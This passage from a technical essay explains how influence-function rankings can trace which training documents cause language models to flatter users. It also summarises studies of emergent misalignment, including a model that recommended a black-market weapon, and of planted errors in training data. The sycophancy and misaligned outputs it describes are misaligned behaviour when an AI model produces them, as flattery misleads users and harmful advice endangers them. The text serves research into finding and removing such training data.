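The wording also needs to vary because it can affect how much sycophancy a prompt elicits. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that statements elicit more sycophancy than questions, and that sycophancy increases when users sound certain or write in the first person. The messages about a friend's work may therefore elicit less flattery than the confident claims. A prompt with an unflattering reply adds its topic and format to the average without adding the behaviour. It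 is safer to replace such prompts with others from the same cell than to delete them, which could leave one format with mostly poems and another with mostly programs.

### Comparing the formats before pooling them

The analyst can apply Kim and colleagues' correction to the columns of the grid before scoring any documents. Suppose the paragraph prompts have a coherence of 0.10, the list prompts have a coherence of 0.12, and the mean cosine between the two groups is 0.03. The corrected cosine is 0.03 divided by 0.11, or about 0.27, so the two formats have something in common, though it may not be flattery. If the corrected cosines between columns were all near zero, the model would have no common direction for flattery across these formats, and the pooled ranking would be little more than a mixture of four separate rankings.

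The next test is to average the prompts within each format, rank the documents for each average and compare the top 100. Two rankings from small sets of prompts will differ somewhat even if format has no effect, so the comparison needs a baseline. The analyst can split each format's 16 prompts into two sets of eight, each with two works of each kind and equal numbers of short and long replies, then compare how many top documents two sets share when their formats match with how many they share when their formats differ.

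If sets with the same format share 60 of their top 100 documents and sets with different formats share 15, format has a large effect on the ranking. If the figures are 60 and 55, format has little effect. If both are around 10, eight prompts are too few to give a stable ranking, and the test provides little evidence about format. The same comparison works for topics and wordings, by grouping the prompts by row or by type of message.

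Documents that rank highly in only one format are worth checking, because some will only resemble the replies in layout, while others may have taught the model to flatter in that format alone. If a document ranks near the top for all four formats, no single format can explain its rank, but something common to all 64 prompts still might, such as a request to judge a piece of work.

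## Recognising when generic documents have taken over

A document that ranks near the top for every format of flattery may rank just as high for an unrelated request, such as converting miles into kilometres. Averaging fails mainly by promoting generic documents like this, because a moderate score on every prompt can give a higher average than a high score on only the relevant ones. Suppose a training document in which an adviser praises a hopeless business plan scores 8 on the grid's 16 business-plan prompts and 0 on the other 48, for an average of 2. A page of courteous questions and answers that contains no flattery but scores 3 on all 64 prompts would outrank it.

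### Long gradients and shared directions

A document can score high on everything for two reasons, which the influence formula separates. Let $s(z) = H^{-1}(-\nabla L(z))$ be the step that the parameters take when document $z$ gets extra weight. Then

$$I_F(z) = \|\nabla F\|\;\|s(z)\|\;\cos\varphi(z),$$

where $\varphi(z)$ is the angle between that step and the measurement gradient. The length of the measurement gradient is the same for every document, so a document ranks high because its step is long, because its step points the right way, or both. Long steps mostly come from large gradients, and large gradients tend to come from documents that the model predicts badly, such as garbled text. A step points the right way for almost every prompt if it makes nearly any polite, fluent reply more probable.

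The invented figures below assume a measurement gradient of length one.

| Document | Length of step | Cosine | Score | Score divided by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled product listing | 30 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.1 |
| Courteous questions and answers | 10 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Story of the flattering courtier | 5 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |

One form of normalising divides each score by the length of the step. This moves the garbled listing from joint first to last, but the page of questions and answers stays ahead of the courtier because its advantage comes from the direction of its step. Normalising can't remove a document that actually pushes the model towards all the replies at once.

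A garbled listing with a long gradient would move the model a long way if given extra weight, so the gradient's length isn't an error. Normalising the gradient measures what share of a document's total effect goes into the behaviour, rather than how much the document would change the behaviour. Normalising also favours very short fragments, such as the datelines that Sindlinger and colleagues found.

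### Examples that rank first for thousands of inputs

Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) described this problem for image classifiers in *RelatIF*. They found that influence functions kept returning the same few training examples for quite different test images, and that many of these were outliers or mislabelled. Their remedy, relative influence, divides influence by step length, as in the last column above. They also proposed dividing by the expected change in the model's losses, which gave similar results.

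They tested both measures on a simple classifier of handwritten digits. The first two rows below cover the top five training examples for each of 10,000 test images, so up to 50,000 different examples could have appeared. For the last three rows, they took 100 test images, removed the top example for each one and retrained the classifier.

| | Ordinary influence | Relative influence |
|---|---|---|
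| Different examples in the top-five lists | 4,984 | 29,317 |
| Average probability the model gives their labels | 0.27 | 0.92 |
| Change in loss on the test image | 0.0106 | 0.0084 |
| Size of the change in parameters | 0.039 | 0.004 |
| Overall change in losses on the training set | 0.879 | 0.080 |

Under ordinary influence, each example in the lists appeared about ten times on average. The low probabilities confirm that the model got most of these examples wrong. Examples selected by relative influence had about four fifths as much effect on the test image and a tenth as much on everything else. So in this classifier, long gradients explain much of the overlap between lists, and normalising removes much of it. A small network for colour photographs gave almost the same counts, 4,869 and 26,381.

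Relative influence doesn't necessarily rank thematic documents highly. Barshan and colleagues also trained a small network to guess the language of a surname. For the Russian name Vasyukov, ordinary influence returned Russian names that the network had mistaken for Japanese, such as Nasikan and Bakai. Relative influence returned Gasyukov, Tzarakov and other names ending in "kov". These names explain the single prediction better, but they are close surface matches. An analyst who normalises still has to average over varied prompts to remove such matches.

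Schoenegger and Roth (2026) raise this concern for language models in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, warning that the highest-ranked examples tend to be globally influential outliers and that they repeat one another. They fine-tuned three models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, scored about 87,000 fine-tuning examples for 1,000 test items, and measured how well the gradients of ten selected examples could reconstruct the test item's gradient. A score of 0 decibels means the reconstruction is no better than a vector of zeros.

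Ten random examples scored −2.6 decibels, and the ten best BM25 matches scored about +22. The ten examples that DataInf, an influence approximation, ranked as most helpful for a test item scored −21.5. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that the usual top-ten list is less relevant to the test item than a random selection.

A simpler explanation is that their score penalises long gradients. At −21.5 decibels, the squared error is about 140 times the squared length of the test item's gradient, which the ten selected examples are meant to reconstruct. The weights on those examples can't be negative and must add up to one, so they can't shrink the reconstruction towards zero. An error that large therefore requires some of the selected gradients to be at least ten times as long as the test item's. The ten least influential examples scored −0.1, which is about what gradients close to zero would score.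 The experiment is good evidence that gradient length determines much of a DataInf ranking, but weaker evidence that the top examples are irrelevant. Schoenegger and Roth also did not count how often the same examples recurred across test items.

### When the average has the same top documents as every prompt

In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) show, on a small scale, generic training examples at the top of an averaged list. They fine-tuned BERT-base, a small language model from 2018, on SST-2, a collection of phrases from film reviews labelled positive or negative. They then picked 50 training examples and 100 test items at random.

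They scored each example by training the finished model for up to one more epoch without it, then comparing the test losses with the average over the runs that each left out one of the 50 examples. They repeated this with 100 random orderings of the data and averaged the results. This method uses no gradient approximation, so the scores reflect what further training actually did.

Two training examples, "outnumber the hits by three-to-one" (labelled negative) and "a fresh infusion" (labelled positive), were the most influential for almost every test item. They also ranked highest in the average over the test items. Nearly all the other scores were close to zero. A single test item would usually have given the same top two, so someone who read only the averaged list might have wrongly concluded that averaging had found what matters for sentiment in general.

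Wei and colleagues infer that these two examples, out of the 50, mattered most for learning to classify sentiment well in general. They may be right, but they also note that the negative example is hard, since "hits" is normally a positive word in a film review, and hard examples often have large gradients. They do not report gradient lengths for the two examples, so we can't tell whether the examples ranked highly because of the length of their gradients or the direction.

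The setting also makes generic examples unusually likely to rank highly. Every SST-2 item has the same question and one of two answers, so the test items have far more in common than 64 varied requests for flattery. Most of them may have had no close match among the only 50 examples ranked. A search of the whole training set could have put more specific examples above these two.

The documents that most influence a model in general may also change as training progresses. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) scored pretraining examples without any prompts, by how much closer each one's update brings the parameters to their final values. Across 18 training runs of the Pythia models, literature was more influential early on, and science and computing became more influential later. The scores don't measure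 influence on particular answers, but these results suggest that a document could be generic at one checkpoint and not at another, so an analyst should test for generic documents at the checkpoint used for the ranking.

### Removing the top documents for seven broad behaviours

A ranking can work properly and still put generic documents at the top, because there may be nothing more specific to find. In 2026, Rosser and Lee reported experiments that suggest this.

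They started with OLMo 3 7B after mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that concentrates on mathematics, code, instructions and written-out reasoning. They fine-tuned it with LoRA on about 25,000 documents, a 1% sample of the data behind the official fine-tuned version. Then they chose seven behaviours that were more common after fine-tuning:

- using bold text and other formatting
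- presenting both sides of an issue
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning liberal on political questions
- favouring the Chinese government's positions
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

For each behaviour, Rosser and Lee wrote 100 test questions and had a judge model score the answers. They ranked all 25,000 documents with four kinds of method. EK-FAC estimated influence on a set of prompts. A second judge model rated each document. They also used a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations, to look for signs of the behaviour. The last method compared how fine-tuning had shifted the activations for a document with how it had shifted them for prompts that call for the behaviour. They removed the top 10% of documents, and in another round the top 25%, then retrained the model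 and compared it with one trained without the same number of randomly chosen documents.

Refusal was the only behaviour that targeted removal clearly reduced more than random removal did, and the probe and the judge worked best for it. The probe also seemed to succeed for ethical frameworks, but that retrained model had hardly become an assistant and scored like the starting model on every other behaviour.

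The most surprising result is that removing 2,500 top-ranked documents did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" less often, even though only about 0.2% of the documents, or roughly 50, combine "valid" with a word like "feelings" or "concern". Rosser and Lee do not report how many of those 50 were among the 2,500. They also deleted the bold markers from documents that used them, and the share of answers with bold text did not fall.

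Next, they fine-tuned the starting model on coding problems alone, and separately on reasoning and science problems alone. Every behaviour except refusal still appeared, although bold text and validating feelings were less prominent. Coding problems contain little about politics or ethics, so it's hard to see how specific documents could have taught the model its views on either. Adding the top 25% of documents from the probe's or the judge's ranking to the coding data restored refusal, so refusal seems to have distinctive documents that a method can find.

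Rosser and Lee's best guess is that fine-tuning mostly elicits these behaviours rather than teaching them. On this account, the starting model already has an assistant character with many habits, and almost any assistant-like data brings out the whole character. The starting model gave a usable assistant answer only 14.5% of the time, compared with 49% after fine-tuning. When they compared only usable answers, or started the model's reasoning with "Okay", the difference between the two models shrank for all seven behaviours and disappeared for some. Filtering also worked somewhat better when they started from the model before mid-training, especially for validating feelings.

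### A check with known bad data

To test whether the methods were too weak to find the right documents, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless chat examples. They then used each method to select 6,000 examples to remove.

| How they chose the 6,000 examples | Financial examples among them | Misaligned answers after retraining |
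|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activation shifts | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Judge model | 5,837 | 0.0% |
| Known source | 6,000 | 0.0% |

The judge model and the probe clearly pass this test, which makes their failures on the broad behaviours more informative. EK-FAC barely passes, beating random removal by 1.8 percentage points, which is only about one standard error with 800 answers per model. It also removed more of the financial examples than the activation method but left twice as much misalignment. Either it missed the financial examples that mattered most, or retraining is noisy enough to explain the difference.

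About 29% of the documents EK-FAC selected were harmless chat examples. We would expect this if generic documents had taken some of the top places, because ordinary chat makes fluent answers more probable, including fluent bad advice. But a weak method that didn't favour generic documents would also select many harmless examples. Rosser and Lee did not score the documents on unrelated prompts, for this mixture or for the seven behaviours, so nobody knows whether their top documents were generic.

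Generic documents could explain why EK-FAC failed on the seven behaviours, but they less easily explain why the judge failed, since it doesn't use gradients. The judge's instructions may have been the problem. The ones Rosser and Lee publish for validating feelings tell it to ignore the topic and look for compliance, deference and hedging, which is an indirect way to find documents that comfort people.

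Even a perfect ranking could fail a removal test. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes such a case. Researchers fine-tuned the base model of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's fine-tuning data. The answers were either Gemini 3.1 Pro's or the original ones, which other models had written. The trained model often doubted that the year was 2026 after training on Gemini's answers, but seldom did after training on the original ones.

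For 734 of the prompts, at least one of the two answers mentioned a date. Using Gemini's answers for these prompts and the original answers for the rest was enough to produce the doubt. Using the original answers for these prompts and Gemini's for the rest prevented it. But when the researchers dropped the 734 prompts and kept Gemini's answers for the rest, the doubt was almost as common as before. A small, distinctive group of documents had a large effect, but a removal test would not have detected it because the remaining documents produced the same behaviour.

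Rosser and Lee's removal results could therefore mean either that the behaviour has no distinctive documents or that it has some that other documents can replace. Their coding-only experiment is better evidence that it has none, at least for political leaning and presenting both sides. If almost any assistant-like data brings out such a behaviour, then a list of ordinary assistant answers is the correct result of an influence ranking.

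### Four checks on an averaged ranking

An analyst can test for generic documents without retraining the model. The checks below need a second set of prompts unrelated to the behaviour. For flattery, this set could include unit conversions, capital cities, recipes and small programming tasks. It should have as many prompts as the flattery set and a similar mix of reply formats. The general prompts in the Wikipedia study would be less suitable, because they share company names with the studied prompts.

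One check is to average the scores over the flattery prompts and over a set of unrelated prompts, then count the documents that appear in both top-100 lists. In a corpus of 25,000 documents, two unrelated lists would share fewer than one document on average, so even five shared documents are well above chance. A better baseline, as in the comparison of formats, is the overlap between two halves of the flattery set, with every list based on the same number of prompts. If the overlap with unrelated prompts comes close to that baseline, generic documents may have taken over the flattery list.

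Repeating the count after normalising shows which of the two causes is at work. The figures here are invented.

| Two halves of the flattery set | Flattery and unrelated prompts | The same after normalising | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 | 8 | Documents with long gradients |
| 60 | 50 | 45 | Documents that move the model on everything |
| 60 | 5 | 5 | Few generic documents |
| 8 | 5 | 5 | Too few prompts for a stable ranking |

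The overlap depends on a few documents, so the analyst should also correlate the averaged flattery scores with the averaged scores on unrelated prompts across the whole corpus. Suppose a document's flattery score is the sum of a general part and an independent flattery part, and its score on unrelated prompts contains only the general part. The squared correlation is then the general part's share of the variance in the flattery scores. A correlation of 0.5 means a share of 25%, and 0.9 means 81%. Noise from individual prompts lowers the correlation, so the real share may be higher. A correlation above about 0.7 is worrying because at least half of the variation in the flattery scores is then unrelated to flattery.

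Two sets of prompts can produce fairly similar influence rankings and still differ in how well they separate one kind of training example from another. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports influence scores for 200 training examples on several sets of prompts. Two sets of harmful prompts gave a rank correlation of 0.86, and their top-50 lists shared 40 examples. Two random top-50 lists from 200 examples would share 12 or 13 on average, so the analyst has to consider the size of the corpus when interpreting an overlap. A set that combined harmful and harmless prompts had correlations of 0.63 to 0.72 with the other two, but it separated training examples of refusal from examples of compliance much better, by 0.72 standard deviations instead of 0.08 to 0.25.

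If the top lists overlap heavily but the correlation is low, a few generic documents probably fill the top places while the rest of the ranking is still informative. Excluding those documents may be enough.

For each of the top 50 documents, the analyst looks at its score on each prompt, divided by the standard deviation of that prompt's scores. If most of a document's average comes from one or two prompts, the document is probably a surface match that averaging has not yet moved down the ranking.

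Scores that are even across prompts are harder to interpret, because thematic and generic documents can both have them. Only their scores on unrelated prompts distinguish the two. A reasonable rule of thumb is to call a document generic if its average score on unrelated prompts is more than half its average on flattery prompts. If most of the top 50 meet that condition, generic documents have taken over, and the analyst should try a contrast with control prompts before interpreting the list.

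The last check is to read the top 50 documents. It comes last because a reader who expects flattery will tend to find it. To limit this, a colleague can remove any documents that are also in the top 50 for the unrelated prompts, shuffle the rest of the two lists together, and hide which list each document came from. The reader then marks the documents that show or describe flattery. Finding it in 20 documents from one list and 2 from the other is good evidence of a theme, but finding it in 6 and 4 is not, even if the 6 look convincing. The removed documents need reading too, because having many of them is itself a bad sign.

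The kind of document that fills the list can also indicate why generic documents rank highly. Garbled text, wrong answers and odd formatting suggest that documents rank highly because their gradients are large. Datelines and other fragments suggest that normalising has favoured short documents. Polished, courteous answers on every subject suggest that the ranking reflects whatever makes the model a fluent assistant.

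If polished answers still rank highest after normalising and after a contrast, the analyst can follow Rosser and Lee's other experiment and fine-tune the starting model on coding problems alone. If the model still flatters, searching the fine-tuning data for documents about flattery was probably hopeless, and it would be better to search the pretraining or mid-training data. If the flattery disappears, something in the omitted data matters, and the ranking has not placed it at the top.

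## Removing what the prompts share by accident

Normalising removes garbled product listings from the top of a ranking, but the page of courteous questions and answers stays there. An analyst can lower that page's rank only by changing what the ranking measures or how it weights the different directions in parameter space.

### Subtracting the average over control prompts

The simplest change is to score every document on control prompts as well and subtract. A flattery prompt's gradient has three parts: the behaviour $b$, the part $c$ that all the prompts share for other reasons, and a prompt-specific part $e_i$. A good control prompt has the same $c$ and a specific part of its own, $e'_j$, but no $b$. With $n$ flattery prompts and $n_0$ control prompts, the difference between the two average gradients is

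$$\nabla F - \nabla F_0 \;=\; b \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{j=1}^{n_0} e'_j .$$

This contrast leaves out what the flattery prompts and the controls share. Influence scores are linear in the measurement, so a document's score for the contrast is its average score on the flattery prompts minus its average score on the controls. The table continues the three-document example with 20 prompts of each kind.

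| Document | Flattery prompts | Control prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse brochure (lexical) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Story of the courtier (thematic) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Courteous questions and answers (generic) | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The generic document falls from 3 to 0, and the story of the courtier moves to first place. Averaging over more flattery prompts could not have moved it there, however many were used.

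Subtraction adds noise, however. The prompt-specific parts of the two sets are independent, so their variances add even though the averages are subtracted. If $s$ is again the standard deviation of the overlap scores on one prompt, the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of

$$s\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n_0}} .$$

The noise in the mean score is 0.22$s$ for 20 flattery prompts alone and rises to 0.32$s$ with 20 controls. In the earlier calculation for 5 million documents, a thematic document with a mean score of 0.5$s$ needed about 120 independent prompts to exceed the noise. With controls, it would need about 250 flattery prompts and 250 controls.

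An analyst can reduce this added noise in two ways. The first is to write a large control set once and use it for every behaviour. With 200 controls and 20 flattery prompts, the noise is 0.23$s$, hardly more than with no controls. The second is to write a matching control for each flattery prompt, for example one that pastes in the same lighthouse poem but asks for a paragraph on its rhyme scheme. The brochure then scores well on both prompts, and most of its score cancels. If the overlap scores within a matched pair have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the difference is $2s^2(1-\rho)/n$, which is lower than the variance without controls whenever $\rho$ is above one half. At a correlation of 0.8, 20 matched pairs leave noise of only 0.14$s$.

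The choice of control prompts determines what the subtraction removes. Unit conversions remove the credit documents get for fluent English, but leave the credit for anything to do with judging a person's work. Questions about the same poems remove both. But if the replies to those questions open with "What a wonderful poem!", the subtraction also removes some of the credit for flattery.

The shared part also has to be the same size in both sets. Suppose the control prompts have longer gradients and the generic document scores 6 on them. Its difference is then −3, and an ordinary page of questions and answers looks as if it discouraged flattery. One fix is to multiply the control average by a factor $\beta$ before subtracting it:

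$$\beta \;=\; \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(I_F,\,I_{F_0})}{\operatorname{Var}(I_{F_0})} ,$$

where the covariance and variance are across the documents in the corpus. This makes the adjusted scores uncorrelated with the control scores. If $\beta$ comes out at 0.5, the generic document is back at 0.

There is little direct evidence for control subtraction. The Wikipedia study of animal welfare used control prompts, but it compared the two rankings side by side rather than subtracting one average from the other. The case for subtraction rests mainly on the algebra and on experiments with a closely related contrast.

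### Two answers to one prompt

The best-matched control for a prompt is the same prompt with a different answer. Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022), in *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, used this idea to find training examples that make a news summariser name the wrong person or place. They argued that lowering the probability of a wrong summary doesn't make the right one more likely, since the model could produce many other outputs instead. So they looked for training examples that favour the wrong summary over a corrected version. A two-class classifier doesn't need this comparison, because making one class less likely makes the other more likely.

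To test the method, the researchers planted errors in a set of news summaries. In one case, they changed "London" to "Belfast" in some summaries of articles that mention London. The 1,234 altered examples made up 0.6% of the data. After training, they collected five summaries in which the model had made this mistake, corrected the city in each, and ranked the training data by the contrast between the two versions.

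The method has two other new components. It replaces gradient products with a few actual training steps, and it trains a classifier on the highest- and lowest-ranked examples to smooth the scores. The table shows the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 100 if all the altered examples rank first and about 0.6 if the order is random.

| Version | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Full method | 96.4 |
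| Without the classifier | 86.5 |
| Without the contrast | 17.7 |
| TracIn | 2.1 |
| TracIn with the contrast and the classifier | 86.8 |

The wording is ambiguous, so the row without the contrast may also leave out the classifier. Even so, the contrast accounts for most of the drop. Without it, the altered examples still ranked well above average, and a randomly chosen altered example outranked a randomly chosen ordinary one about 93% of the time. But there were more than 160 ordinary examples for every altered one, so the small share of ordinary examples that scored higher was enough to crowd the top of the list. Generic documents displace relevant ones in the same way in a ranking for flattery.

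The number of error examples mattered much less. Without the classifier, going from 5 examples to 15 raised the area from 68 to 72 for another pair of places, Wales and Scotland. Averaging helps little once a contrast has cancelled nearly everything two summaries have in common.

This case was about as favourable as one could design, because the two versions differ in a single name. Sindlinger and colleagues' grammar pairs also differ by only a word or so, but the contrast mattered for just two of their four points of grammar and made little difference for facts.

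For facts, the contrast made BM25 worse. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" share the word "Paris", so subtracting one from the other removes it and leaves only "France" against "Germany". A sentence that mentions only France then scores about as well as one that mentions both Paris and France. BM25 improved substantially when it ranked by the correct sentence alone. The contrast hurt the gradient methods less, presumably because the gradient for "France" still depends on the words before it. Still, removing what two answers share may also remove part of the evidence.

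### Weighting sampled answers by their scores

Flattery has no one-word correction. Paulo and colleagues avoided the need for one in their study of bad career advice by contrasting the model's own answers, ten to each prompt. They weighted each answer's gradient by its judged score, from 0 to 9, minus the mean score for that prompt:

$$g \;=\; \sum_i \sum_j \,(q_{ij}-\bar q_i)\,\nabla \log p(\text{answer}_{ij}\mid \text{prompt}_i;\,\theta).$$

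Here $q_{ij}$ is the score of answer $j$ to prompt $i$, and $\bar q_i$ is the mean score for that prompt. The weighting comes from GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that trains a model on how much better each answer is than the others to the same prompt.

To see what cancels, take the lighthouse poem and a judge who scores flattery. One answer calls the poem magnificent and gets 8, and another says that the metre limps and gets 2. The mean is 5, so the weights are +3 and −3. Write the two gradients as $u+d_1$ and $u+d_2$, where $u$ is everything they have in common, such as fluent English, poetry, magazines and lighthouses. The weighted sum is

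$$3(u+d_1) - 3(u+d_2) \;=\; 3(d_1-d_2).$$

The common part cancels exactly for any number of answers, because deviations from a mean always add up to zero. If the weights were the raw scores instead, the sum would be $10u + 8d_1 + 2d_2$, where the common part $u$ has the largest weight. If both answers had scored 6, both deviations would be zero. A prompt whose answers all get the same score therefore adds nothing, even if they are all very flattering.

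Another reason for centring applies when the answers are random draws from the model. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so the gradient of the log-probability, averaged over everything the model might write, is zero. With unlimited draws, the raw and centred weights would therefore give the same direction, the one that raises the expected score fastest. With only ten draws, centring removes much of the sampling error.

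The contrast does not remove anything that rises and falls with the score. If the flattering answers are also longer, the contrast still includes length, and if the blunt answers are also curt, it still includes warmth. Separating flattery from warmth requires some answers that are both warm and honest.

An answer with an unusual score can also dominate its prompt. If nine answers score 8 and one scores 2, the weights are 0.6 for each of the nine and −5.4 for the last. That one answer, including its incidental wording, then carries half of the total absolute weight.

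The third problem arises when the model always flatters. All its answers score 8 or 9, so the weights are small and mostly reflect noise in the judge's scoring. The analyst would have to supply blunt answers from another source, and these would differ from the model's own in vocabulary and style as well as in flattery. Paulo and colleagues didn't have this problem because their model gave misaligned answers a little under half the time.

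### What retraining showed

Removing the top fifth of this ranking lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 40%, and removing the bottom fifth raised it to almost 55%. Each figure is an average over 12 retrainings. For comparison, Paulo and colleagues ranked the same examples with WildGuard, a classifier of harmful text. Removing the fifth that WildGuard considered most harmful made no significant difference, and removing the least harmful fifth raised the rate only to about 47%.

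Training on small slices of the data produced bigger differences. A model trained only on the top-ranked tenth had a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points higher than a model trained on a random tenth, and a model trained only on the bottom tenth had a rate about 20 points lower than the random baseline.

The examples fit a theme that the evaluation prompts don't mention. The ten highest-ranked include advice to learn outdated programming languages or "get a certification in typewriting" to succeed in technology. One of the ten lowest suggests that a would-be salesperson practise pitches on friends, which is hardly bad advice. The prompts ask about things like a burning pan of oil or what the model would do as ruler of the world, so shared words can't explain the order. A judge model's ratings of the examples for wrongness and overconfidence correlated moderately with influence, but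 selecting data by these ratings affected misalignment less than selecting it by influence.

Paulo and colleagues also checked how much the ranking depends on the choice of prompts. Using only half of the questions made little difference. They also built separate rankings from three groups of questions: persona and worldview, everyday interpersonal advice, and safety. A ranking built from one group predicted misalignment on the other groups nearly as well as on its own.

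This shows that the rankings don't depend on one group's subject matter. It doesn't rule out generic documents, which would rank equally high for every group, and there is some sign that the rankings include them. Training on only the least influential fifth lowered the rate of bad career advice from about 95% to just under 80%. Careers were the subject of the fine-tuning data, so some of the high-ranked examples may be the ones that teach the fine-tuning task most effectively.

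The researchers got a more reassuring result when they trained a model on half good and half bad advice, on the same subject and in the same format. WildGuard identified the bad advice almost perfectly, while EK-FAC made noticeably more mistakes. Yet removing the top fifth of examples ranked by EK-FAC reduced misalignment slightly more than removing WildGuard's top fifth, because the bad examples EK-FAC found were more damaging.

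These results don't isolate the effect of centring, because Paulo and colleagues report no ranking without it. Every training example in the main experiment is a short piece of bad career advice, so the contrast had no recipes or lighthouse brochures to push down, and a plain average might have done nearly as well. The collapse that Ladhak and colleagues saw suggests that it might have done much worse, but they were looking for rare altered examples among hundreds of thousands of ordinary ones.

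### Measuring a concept instead of an answer

Another way to ignore the wording of an answer is to leave the answer's probability out of the measurement. As a language model reads a text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, its activations. Researchers can often find a direction in these activations that tracks a trait such as flattery, for instance by subtracting the average activations for blunt replies from those for flattering ones. Kowal and colleagues use such a direction, $v$, as the measurement:

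$$f_v(x) \;=\; v^{\top} a(x;\theta), \qquad \nabla f_v(x) \;=\; J(x)^{\top} v .$$

Here $a(x;\theta)$ is the activation of one layer on text $x$, and $J(x)$ describes how that activation changes with the parameters. The rest of the influence formula stays the same. A document now scores high if training on it would move the activations further towards the trait, whether or not it makes any particular word more probable. The measurement can still partly reflect the prompt, because $J(x)$ depends on $x$.

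Kowal and colleagues illustrate the difference with a single prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on a mixture of neutral and bigoted answers to political survey questions, then asked it how to get revenge on someone who had hurt you deeply. The model recommended a weapon from the black market, adding that the sellers require only "identity verification like any other online service" and that freedom of speech laws protect a recorded threat.

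To summarise which training examples were influential, the researchers grouped them with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into thousands of features that each respond to a recognisable kind of text. The most influential groups under the ordinary measurement concerned legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences. When the researchers used the concept measurement with a direction for "evil", the top groups concerned slavery and race relations, conspiracy theories, criminality and criticism of society, and consisted almost entirely of examples from the bigoted half of the data.

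The legal terms are plausible surface matches, since the reply discusses verification and the law. But the example is less decisive than it looks, because the bigoted answers are about conspiracy theories and race, and the concept measurement may have detected those subjects as much as the malice. Kowal and colleagues also note that the top concept group scored nearly 2,000 times as high as the top group under the ordinary measurement. That ratio has no clear meaning, because one score is a change in activation and the other is a change in log-probability.

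Their retraining experiments are stronger evidence. They used four fine-tuning sets, each with half its examples faulty: bigoted opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or wrong answers to school mathematics problems. They removed the highest-ranked examples, retrained, and had a judge rate how evil the new model was. The concept measurement beat the ordinary one on all four sets. Training on only a small, highly ranked part of the data could also produce a much higher evil score than training on all of it. With insecure code, the score rose from about 1% to about 10%.

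The advantage was smaller on realistic data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, and tried to keep only the safest examples. When they kept very little of the data, the concept measurement did slightly worse than the ordinary one, though within the margin of error. It did better once they kept more than 10%.

A much simpler method, Vector Filter, did best there. It measures each training example's activation along the direction $v$ and uses no gradients. A model trained on the 5% of the data it ranked safest followed instructions as well as one trained on all the data, and its evil score was 0.8 instead of 2.3. On the mathematics problems, however, Vector Filter sometimes failed completely. Wrong sums don't look evil, so a method that only reads the examples can't detect them. Kowal and colleagues explain in a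 summary of the work that gradient-based methods are more reliable when the training data is very different from the behaviour.

The ordinary measurement averaged over only a few replies, which matters when deciding whether to average over prompts. Like the concept measurement, it used only the replies that showed the trait most strongly, apparently five at most. The procedure also doesn't require those replies to answer different questions.

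The experiments show that a concept direction beats the log-probability of a few answers, but not whether it would beat a contrast between answers or a log-probability averaged over 64 varied prompts. Either of these might remove the same legal terms and recipes.

The concept measurement takes hardly any more computing time than the ordinary one (1,170 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161), but its results depend entirely on the direction $v$. If the flattering replies used to find $v$ were also warmer and longer than the blunt ones, then $v$ mixes flattery with warmth and length, and using more prompts will not separate them. A document can also strengthen the model's internal sign of flattery without changing what the model writes.

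### Down-weighting the directions that prompts share

The remaining remedy leaves the measurement alone and changes the curvature correction. In TrackStar, Chang and colleagues use a matrix $R$ that records how large the gradients typically are along each direction, and mix an estimate from the training documents with one from the evaluation prompts:

$$R \;=\; \lambda R_{\text{eval}} + (1-\lambda) R_{\text{train}} .$$

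TrackStar splits the inverse of $R$ evenly, multiplying both the prompt's gradient and the document's by $R^{-1/2}$. Directions along which the prompts have large gradients therefore count for less. Chang and colleagues introduced the mixture because their top results kept matching the template of the question, such as "is located in the following country", whichever place the question was about.

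They chose $\lambda$ so that the correction shrinks roughly the 1,000 strongest of 65,536 directions. This gave $\lambda = 0.90$ for a set of Wikipedia sentences and $0.99$ for a web corpus, whose longer passages have larger gradients. Using $R_{\text{eval}}$ alone would greatly inflate any direction that the prompts hardly use.

To test the mixture, they ranked 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences for 5,415 facts, with and without $R_{\text{eval}}$. Including it raised the share of facts with a supporting sentence in the top ten from 41% to 50%. It barely changed how much the top sentences affected the model. One extra training step on a top-ranked sentence raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 0.90% with the mixture and 0.87% without it.

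In that task the analyst wants what distinguishes one prompt from the next, and the shared part is a nuisance. With an averaged measurement for flattery it's the other way round, because the flattery is in the shared part. One might expect the correction to suppress it. In fact, for a plain mean of the prompts' gradients, it leaves the balance between flattery and everything else they share as it was. Let $\bar g$ be the mean gradient of the prompts and $C$ the covariance of their gradients. Then $R_{\text{eval}} = \bar g\bar g^{\top} + C$. Writing $A$ for $\lambda C + (1-\lambda)R_{\text{train}}$, we get

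$$R^{-1}\bar g \;=\; \bigl(A+\lambda\,\bar g\bar g^{\top}\bigr)^{-1}\bar g \;=\; \frac{A^{-1}\bar g}{1+\lambda\,\bar g^{\top}A^{-1}\bar g} .$$
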